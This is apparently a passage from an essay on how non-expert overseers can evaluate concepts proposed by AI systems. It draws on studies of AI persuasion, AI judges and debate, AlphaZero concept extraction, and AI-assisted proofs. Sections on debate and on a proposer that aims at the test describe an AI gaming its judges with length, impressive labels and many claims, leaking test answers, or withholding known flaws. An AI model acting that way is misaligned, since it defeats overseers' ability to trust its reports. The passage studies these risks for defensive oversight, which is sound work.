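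Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied how ratings of research ideas change after the ideas are carried out. An earlier study had found that experts rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from other researchers. They assigned ideas of both kinds at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on one and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then rated the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Ratings of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

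The projects were short and all about language processing, and the models have since improved. But the study is a reason to be wary of first impressions of a concept proposed by a machine, because an idea that reads well can get a high rating before anyone has tested it in practice.

### When AI systems are the adopters

AI systems can adopt a concept much faster than people. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. A human community might take decades to reuse that many results.

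These uses are weaker evidence than the same number of uses by different people. The agents were copies of one system working towards one goal, so their errors were probably highly correlated. By the earlier formula, if ρ is 0.5, even a million agents count for no more than two independent judges. Using models from different companies may not help much. Gangloff used models from two companies to judge theorems, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.895. Some of this agreement may reflect real differences between the theorems, so the correlation doesn't measure shared errors directly.

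Machine use can still reveal some faults quickly. If a definition leaves out a case that a later theorem needs, the proof will fail, and thousands of attempts may expose the problem within days. But a definition that makes theorems too easy, like the engineer's definition of "safe", won't cause any failures. This is less of a risk with Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement uses only familiar concepts, so a misleading definition inside the proof can't change what the theorem says.

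Early adoption can also make a poor definition hard to replace. AxiomMath has translated about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, an online reference work in algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean, and expects AI agents to build on the result. AxiomMath's founder, Carina Hong, warns in UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* that poor early engineering decisions could embed errors in such a library. If agents keep using a definition because millions of lines depend on it, their continued use is weak evidence that the definition is good.

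Machine adoption would be better evidence if the systems could choose between rival concepts, worked on different problems and could switch easily. It would also help if they had been trained differently and none of them had proposed the concept. Even then, their choices would mainly show what is useful to machines, which may need different concepts from people.

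## What an overseer without expertise can judge

Most of the tests so far need a judge who knows the subject. The overseer often won't know it, and if the proposer is more capable than any human, perhaps nobody will. The table lists what each test requires of the judge, what a machine can check, and what the overseer has to get from someone else.

| Test | The judge must know | A machine can check | Someone else must supply |
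|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | which cases are clear, and which kinds will matter later | whether the definition gives the agreed answer in each case | a list that covers every important kind of case |
| Independent definitions | what the authors had read and what they all assumed | proofs that the definitions are equivalent | evidence that the attempts were separate |
| Simplicity | which vocabulary is fair to measure in | the definition's length in that vocabulary | the vocabulary |
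| Unification | which properties are surprising, and which wider domains matter | whether a property holds, and whether it disappears when part of the definition changes | a judgement that the property matters |
| New theorems | which questions were worth answering | how many problems a prover solves with and without the concept | the problems |
| Adoption | why people use the concept | how often people use it, where, and since when | evidence that they chose it independently |

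An overseer can commission a test on known cases without understanding the concept. They ask several people in the field to list cases separately, seal the ones everyone agrees on, and have someone else apply the definition to them. Then they only have to compare the two sets of answers. They still can't tell whether the list omits a whole kind of case, so it helps to recruit people with different jobs. A database administrator will probably think of a program that deletes records sooner than a network engineer.

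The with-and-without test for provers also produces numbers that anyone can read. The overseer can take the test problems from a list published before the concept was proposed, since checking a date takes no mathematics. To judge adoption, the overseer can count separate groups of users instead of individual uses, and ask each group who introduced them to the concept and what else they tried.

Significance and genuine unification are much harder for an outsider to judge. The Legendre symbol and Corfield's "cubeprime" numbers look alike to someone who knows no number theory. Both are defined in separate clauses, both let a law be stated briefly, and a proof checker would accept the theorems about either. A machine can confirm that the Legendre symbol is multiplicative, but the overseer needs a number theorist to explain that this is surprising and connects the symbol to a wider theory.

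### Explanations that only sound good

An overseer might hope to recognise a good concept from a clear explanation of it. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested how well people judge explanations when some of the content is irrelevant. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings and rated an explanation of each from −3 to 3. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind also mentioned brain research that added nothing to the argument.

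One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves. The irrelevant addition was that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe.

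The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

Later studies disagreed about how robust this effect is. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reported that attempts to replicate it had mostly failed. A more recent meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, found a mild but statistically clear effect among laypeople. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites this analysis and adds an online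 study of 430 people, in which neuroscience raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise.

People in the online study rated good explanations only slightly higher than bad ones, even though the bad ones explained nothing. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for bad ones.

Other irrelevant features make explanations more appealing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people prefer explanations that are longer or that add an empty label for the thing they explain. An overseer who hears that some salt dissolved because it was "hexed" may feel they have learned something. This matters for concepts because every proposed concept comes with a new label.

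The overseer's own hopes can also affect the verdict. Scurich and Shniderman had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it didn't.

### Arguing with a capable proposer

The explanations in those experiments were short and not adapted to the reader. An AI system, however, can answer an overseer's doubts one by one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive conversations with AI are in four experiments with 6,923 people.

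In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

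Later experiments added professional canvassers and coached the debaters, who could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The table shows how much further the AI systems moved opinions than each group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
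| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

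Participants barely noticed when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Knowing more about the issue gave some protection, but the AI systems still led by 5.4 points among better-informed participants, compared with 7.0 among less-informed ones.

The effect also extended to decisions about money. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

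Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These experiments were about policies and charity, where people can reasonably disagree, and an overseer checking a definition may be more careful. But the overseer will usually know less about the concept than these participants knew about British politics. It would be sensible for the overseer to ask for a written case of fixed length rather than talk live with the proposer. This won't make the case accurate, since the limited AI system was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

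### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An overseer can check whether people who learn the concept get better at something, instead of judging the explanation. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried this with chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

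AlphaZero doesn't describe its concepts, so the researchers had to extract them. They began with positions where two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, the search finds a preferred line of play and some worse ones. As the network processes each position along a line, its internal units produce a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list of the same length, v, such that

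v · z (preferred line) ≥ v · z (worse line)

at every step. The product v · z comes from multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the lists had only two entries, with z = (3, 5) on the preferred line and z = (1, 5) on the worse one. Then v = (1, 0) gives 3 and 1, which separates the lines using only the first entry. Among the lists that satisfied the conditions, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. Each v was a candidate concept, representing something that AlphaZero's preferred plans had more of. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

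Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

**Teachability.** The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

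**Novelty.** The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept each v only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so a person might already know the idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

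Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
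|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In a puzzle on one of the concepts that a grandmaster seemed to learn, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

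Another concept favoured space and active pieces over winning back material. A grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

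The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the concepts caused the improvement. No grandmaster in the study spent the same time on AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from being reminded to look for strange moves. The researchers made this comparison for the AI student but not for the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players, though they think experts who routinely look for unusual moves are less likely to be affected.

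The sample was also very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the total gain was 11 puzzles, from eight rises, three ties and two falls. If the 13 concepts are the sample, the standard error must be at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they report. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

Another problem for an overseer is that an answer counted as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero's results against strong opponents show that its moves are usually good. For a concept in a new subject, learners' agreement with the proposer would show only that they had learned to imitate the proposer.

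### A teaching trial with a control group

A teaching trial for a new concept needs a control group and an answer key that doesn't come from the proposer. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a proposed concept of program safety helps people find harmful programs. Eighty trainee programmers are randomly assigned to two groups. One group studies a set of worked examples. The other studies the same examples and an explanation of the concept, in the same total time. Each trainee then gets one new program, tested beforehand on a copy of a real system, and has to say what harm it does.

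Suppose that 12 of the 40 trainees in the first group find the harm, and 18 of the 40 in the second. The rates are 30% and 45%, a difference of 15 points. With n trainees in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / n + 0.45 × 0.55 / n).

With 40 trainees per group, the estimated difference is 15 points, with an interval from −6 to 36 points. The concept might be very useful, or it might make people slightly worse. With 400 trainees per group and the same rates, the interval is 8 to 22 points, which excludes zero. If the true rates are 30% and 45%, the overseer needs about 160 trainees per group for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero.

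Small groups of raters can be unreliable. For 15 years, Väth and colleagues had university students rate one of Weisberg's explanations in class. The results varied widely from year to year, and a clear preference for the good explanation without neuroscience emerged only after about 400 ratings.

Giving each trainee more programs helps, but less than recruiting more trainees, because one person's results tend to be similar. If 40 trainees each judge ten programs, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the 400 answers give about as much information as 143 independent ones. At the same rates, the interval would be 4 to 26 points.

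To address the worry about priming in the chess study, a third group could study a decoy, such as a gerrymandered definition with an equally confident explanation. If that group also reaches about 45%, the benefit probably came from having something new to think about.

As with provers, the test must use terms that people understood before the proposal. Trainees who learned the engineer's definition of "safe" could soon apply it almost perfectly. Asking them which programs do harm would expose the definition's mistake, as long as some of the test programs delete data.

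A good result is therefore evidence that a concept is fruitful for a particular task, but weaker evidence that it is correct. A bad result may just mean that the concept is hard to teach. Overseers could use language models as learners to get a larger sample more easily, but copies of one model aren't independent learners, and a concept that helps them may not help people.

### Asking experts

When a test needs judgement, an overseer can ask an expert. In Weisberg's experiment, irrelevant neuroscience misled novices but not experts. An expert can also notice that a kind of case is missing or explain why a theorem matters.

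But experts can misjudge explanations too. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, 84 participants had a doctorate or a more senior position in neuroscience or a related field. The study found no clear evidence that people with more expertise were better at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some experts gave high ratings to explanations that only repeated the result. Experts did much better in a study by Hopkins and colleagues, which Väth and colleagues cite. Their average rating was 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones.

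An overseer can test the experts before relying on them, for example by giving each expert 20 concepts and asking which ones are useful. Half should be little-known concepts that later proved useful and half gerrymandered ones, all with equally polished explanations. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The experts must not recognise the concepts, so the overseer may need to change the names and take examples from neighbouring fields.

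Even an expert who passes may not be able to judge a concept from a system more capable than any human. A number theorist, for example, knows existing number theory, which may be a poor guide to a new kind of concept. Such an expert may be most useful for answering narrower questions, such as "Is this a clear case of harm?" or "Did people want to know this before?" These can have reliable answers even if nobody can say whether the concept is good.

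### AI judges

AI judges are cheap and can read far more than human experts. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models' ratings of how interesting a problem is match people's. Sixty-three people with a college-level mathematics background each rated ten competition problems for interest and difficulty on scales from 0 to 100, and twelve language models rated the same problems.

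Most models' average ratings of interest followed people's fairly closely. The models' averages explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's averages. When Mishra and colleagues split the participants in half, one half's averages explained 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as the two halves agreed with each other.

The models seemed to arrive at their ratings differently, though. Difficulty explained about 47% of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings, but at least 90% for the models trained to reason at length. A judge like this could mistake a complicated concept for an interesting one. Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 participants in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting. The participants disagreed about how important each reason was, while most models gave nearly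 the same answer every time.

Thirty new participants rated some problems that language models had written and found many of them interesting. The ratings of the model closest to people correlated with theirs at only 0.34, which explains about 11% of the variation in people's ratings and could be due to chance. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems didn't agree best about machine-written ones. This part of the study used at most 36 problems, so the correlation is a rough estimate. Still, an overseer who approves an AI judge because it does well on human concepts can't assume it will do well on a machine's concepts.

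These were competition problems, and an interesting problem isn't necessarily a significant one. The models included GPT-5 and o3, and newer ones may do better. But the evidence on definitions is no more reassuring, because the language model in Gangloff's study was little better than chance at identifying Mathlib's important definitions.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each approve 20% of bad concepts. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve only 0.8% of bad concepts. If a shared blind spot accounts for half of each judge's mistakes, all three approve about 10%. If they share all their mistakes, all three approve 20%, the same as a single judge.

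Mishra and colleagues found signs of this when they pooled ratings from different models. They measured how far each pool's spread of ratings was from the human one. By the same measure, two halves of the human group differed by 9.5. GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, scored 21.2 and 21.9 separately and 20.6 together, so combining them barely helped. A pool of o3 and three Mistral models scored 9.07. Adding more models after that usually made the match worse. A pool that matches people's ratings can still be wrong about the concept, because people can be wrong.

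### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts and the overseer decides who wins. The hope is that a non-expert can recognise a mistake once someone points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. For example, an overseer might read the engineer's definition of "safe" many times without noticing that it ignores deletion. But if the opposing system produces a program that meets the definition and empties a copy of the database when run, the overseer needs no expertise to see the problem.

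An opponent also makes checking more efficient. Suppose a proposer's case contains 37 factual claims, about as many as the AI systems made in a conversation with Hackenburg's participants, and the case depends on one false claim. If the overseer pays experts to check 15 claims chosen at random, they have a 15/37, or about 41%, chance of checking the false one. If an honest opponent identifies the false claim, the experts need to check only that one.

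Debate is less promising when no check can settle the disagreement. If one system calls a theorem deep and the other calls it a restatement, the overseer has to decide which argument sounds better. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations with a single persuader rather than debates, but their results suggest what could go wrong. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and making more claims was more persuasive. Hearing from both sides might correct for this, or the system that makes more claims might win.

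An overseer can reduce the problem by giving both sides the same number of words and counting only claims that somebody can check. Having each pair of systems debate twice, switching sides, also helps. If one system wins from both sides, its skill probably decided the outcome.

The opponent must be able to find the flaw and must also report it. Two copies of one model may both overlook deletion, and the overseer would then hear a thorough debate about leaks that never mentions it. So before the real debate, the overseer should give the systems some definitions with known mistakes and count how many the opponent finds. An opponent that finds 18 of 20 can find mistakes of that kind, but it could still withhold others.

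### A proposer that aims at the test

Each of these methods becomes less reliable if the proposer knows how it works. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 concepts a system could propose are good, and a judge approves 90% of good concepts and 5% of bad ones. The judge would approve 9 good concepts and about 50 bad ones. If the system picks at random from the concepts the judge would approve, its choice has only about a 15% chance of being good.

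A second test with the same error rates would leave about 8 good concepts and 2 or 3 bad ones if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. About 77% of those would then be good. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, that share stays at about 15%. So an overseer should combine tests that can fail for different reasons, such as a teaching trial and a set of sealed cases, rather than ask a second AI judge for another rating.

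The calculation assumes that the system chooses among the approved concepts at random. If the system is trained to win approval, the results can be worse than calculated, because it can learn which features the judge likes. The studies in this section identify several features that raise ratings without improving the content, such as irrelevant science, greater length, an empty label and a larger number of claims. If concepts with impressive names get higher ratings in training, the system will tend to produce more impressive names, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

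AlphaZero had no opportunity to learn to impress the people who studied it, because it learned only to win games and researchers extracted its concepts from the network. But extracting concepts doesn't remove the effects of selection. The researchers kept only the few candidates that they could teach to an AI student, so any fault in that filter would affect every concept the grandmasters saw.

A teaching trial is harder to exploit than a rating because learners have to succeed at a task. But a proposer who knows the test problems can write a lesson that gives away the answers without teaching the concept. The overseer should therefore finalize the lesson before anyone draws the problems, which should come from sources the proposer hasn't seen. The overseer should also keep the final trial's results out of the system's training, because each round of feedback would teach the system more about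 how to pass.

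## How long each test takes, and what to decide meanwhile

A proof checker can finish in minutes, a teaching trial takes weeks, and adoption takes years, so the overseer usually has to decide something before most of the results arrive. A proof that appeared in November 2026 shows how widely these times can differ.

### Certified in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s above 1, this is the sum

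ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to all complex numbers except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. These zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the count below a million as 78,498 primes, while an estimate that goes back to Gauss puts it at about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If Riemann was right, the error for primes up to x grows only slightly faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

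On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof he had produced with Claude, made up of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The proof also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They had applied four checks that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

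- The formal statement means the same as the famous one.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement and not some other.
- The proof is valid, and doesn't exploit a bug in Lean.

The computer checks were quick. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and ran independent checkers on the proof. One accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

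The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that the checks would probably take weeks. They took only a day, partly because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. The checkers only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

A new concept has no formal statement that experts have already vetted, and Buzzard shows why that matters. He gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A Lean expert would notice this at once. But AxiomMath recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends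 on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional members of the list. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. But a proof rules out only some mistakes in the statement. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. If the definition instead let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true, and perhaps easier to prove.

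### Finding out what the proof is

For most of history, nobody could check a proof without following it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that the proof-checking software Lean can verify a proof that nobody has followed. In this case Lean certified the proof before people had followed it, and Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

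The starting point is a method Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for proving a similar statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The method counts solutions by constructing a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each one. For example, if a non-zero polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Checking for repeated vanishing normally involves differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

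Alpöge looked for a substitute. In the note, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, he describes chaining "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one more repetition. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

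People began simplifying the proof almost immediately. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines meant for readers and a compact one of about 76,000. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), both prove the same results as the original, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day. The code had shrunk by more than 99% in five days, so its original length was a poor guide to how much code the argument needed. An overseer should likewise be slow to judge a concept by the length of the first text that uses it.

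Reports conflict about how long the proof would be in ordinary language. Alpöge mentioned more than 250,000 pages in his note, and both the Hindustan Times and CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) took the figure literally. On 23 November he said it was a joke. An extract from WIRED's Japanese edition, HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, quotes him saying he finds enormous numbers funny. In the same extract, the mathematician Abhishek Saha expects that people could get a readable proof under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

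By the end of November there were two long expositions, one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155. AI systems did much of the work on them, and no independent person had yet reviewed either in full. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* also describes an analysis by Rubinstein that sets out the core argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. Those two properties conflict in much the same way for whole numbers, where the only multiple of 1,024 smaller than 1,024 in size is 0.

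### Whether the proof contains new concepts

Buzzard told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct, "but we just don't know what the proof is". In the same article, James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Around 2 December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported his view that no human fully understands it yet.

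Other first impressions differ. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from earlier work. Filippo Nuccio said it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador says he isn't a mathematician, and Maynard's caution seems better founded.

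The chain of theta lifts is an obvious candidate for a new concept, because it does something for whole numbers that no earlier method did well. To be fruitful, it would have to help with problems other than the one that prompted it. On 29 November AxiomMath announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of many enlarged number systems. That is promising, but these functions are closely related to Riemann's, and Alpöge had already predicted an extension of this kind. The new proof also assumes three outside theorems, and at the end of November somebody still had to confirm that they are stated correctly in the code.

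Two earlier results had given mathematicians more time. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 3/4, the error in the count of primes up to a trillion could be roughly a billion, compared with roughly a million under the full hypothesis. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who had done this would win a Fields Medal at once.

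Mathematicians who examined the proof recognised many of its ideas. Keating said it used things that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. The Hindustan Times reported that the paper was 199 pages long, while Superinteressante reported 49. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, although he found the papers horribly written. If Keating is right, a result can shock experts without containing many new concepts.

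The other result concerns Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangement the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alon and other mathematicians then worked through the disproof in a companion paper. So for both results, people with a readable argument to start from needed only weeks or months to work out what the machine had done.

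### A timetable

The timetable below combines evidence from these cases with the tests described earlier. It is not a published standard, and the periods are rough.

| Time | What people can learn | What stays open | How far to rely on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | The definition compiles and gives the agreed answers on sealed cases | Whether the cases cover everything that matters | Experiments only |
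| Weeks | How much a prover or a group of learners gains from the concept | Whether the gain carries over to other problems | Provisional use where people can undo the errors |
| Months | What the main arguments are and which ideas in them are new, according to experts | Whether the concept helps people with other aims | Wider use, with a way back |
| Years | Who keeps the concept after trying it on their own problems | Kinds of case that nobody has met yet | Use where errors are permanent, if the earlier tests also went well |

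The first row leaves out the time needed to prepare the sealed cases. Recruiting people to write them could take longer than any later step in that row. Hardware can also cause delays. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

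The second row has the least support, because nobody seems to have run a full with-and-without test on a concept proposed by a machine. The theta lifts would be a good subject. A tester could choose open number theory problems published before 20 November and count how many a prover trained before that date solves with and without the lemmas about chained lifts. AxiomMath's extension isn't such a test, because no one tried to prove the same results without the new method.

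The stages can overlap. Experts can start reading on the first day, and a with-and-without test can start before they finish. A failure at any stage counts immediately. For example, a wrong answer on a clear case counts against the definition even after two years of successful use.

### Provisional acceptance

An overseer can make limited use of a concept before deciding whether to accept it. On the first day of testing the engineer's definition of a safe program, the company could run the programs it approves on a copy of the database. If one of them deletes the records, the engineer has found a flaw in the definition without the company losing any data. After a few weeks of good results, the company could let approved programs work on the real database, provided that it makes a backup every night and gives them no access to records it can't restore.

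How long to wait depends on what waiting would prevent. Suppose that the company saves £2,000 a month if it relies on the definition instead of checking programs by hand. There is a 5% chance that the definition has a fault that would soon destroy the database, and a three-month review would find 80% of such faults. Waiting for the review costs £6,000 in lost savings and cuts the risk from 5% to 1%. The expected loss it avoids is

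(0.05 − 0.01) × (cost of losing the database).

With good backups, a loss might cost £10,000, so waiting avoids an expected loss of only £400 and isn't worth £6,000. Without backups, a loss might cost £1 million, so waiting avoids an expected loss of £40,000 and the company should wait. Waiting breaks even when a loss costs £150,000.

The 5% is the weak point of this calculation. An overseer without expertise has little idea how likely a fault is, and a persuasive proposer will suggest a low figure. If the loss would be £1 million, waiting is worthwhile even at a 1% chance of a fault. Making a backup is usually easier than estimating that chance accurately, so making errors reversible should come first.

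A concept also becomes harder to abandon as more work depends on it, so it helps to record those dependencies. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in its October release a day after publishing them. A sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. Withdrawing three papers after a day was simple, but withdrawing a concept after five years and a few million lines of code would require a complete list of everything that uses it.

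In a formal library the list can be shorter, because a badly chosen concept casts doubt only on theorems whose statements mention it, such as "this program is safe", and not on others, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

The overseer should also write down, before accepting a concept, what would end that acceptance. For example:

- The definition gives the wrong answer in a case that independent experts consider clear.
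- The benefit disappears when the tester repeats the with-and-without test on new problems.
- Experts find that the main theorem only restates the definition.
- After three years, nobody outside the proposer's group uses the concept.

If the definition gives a wrong answer in a clear case, it is incorrect, and the overseer should immediately stop relying on the concept for anything. The other findings suggest that the concept isn't fruitful, and the overseer can phase it out. If the proposer repairs the definition, the overseer should treat it as a new proposal and go back to the first stage.

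The Riemann proof could also be withdrawn, though this is unlikely, if someone found a mistake in Mathlib's statement or a bug that all the checkers share. Lean has had a bug that let it accept invalid proofs, but the Hindustan Times notes that people have written versions of its kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

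### What waiting costs

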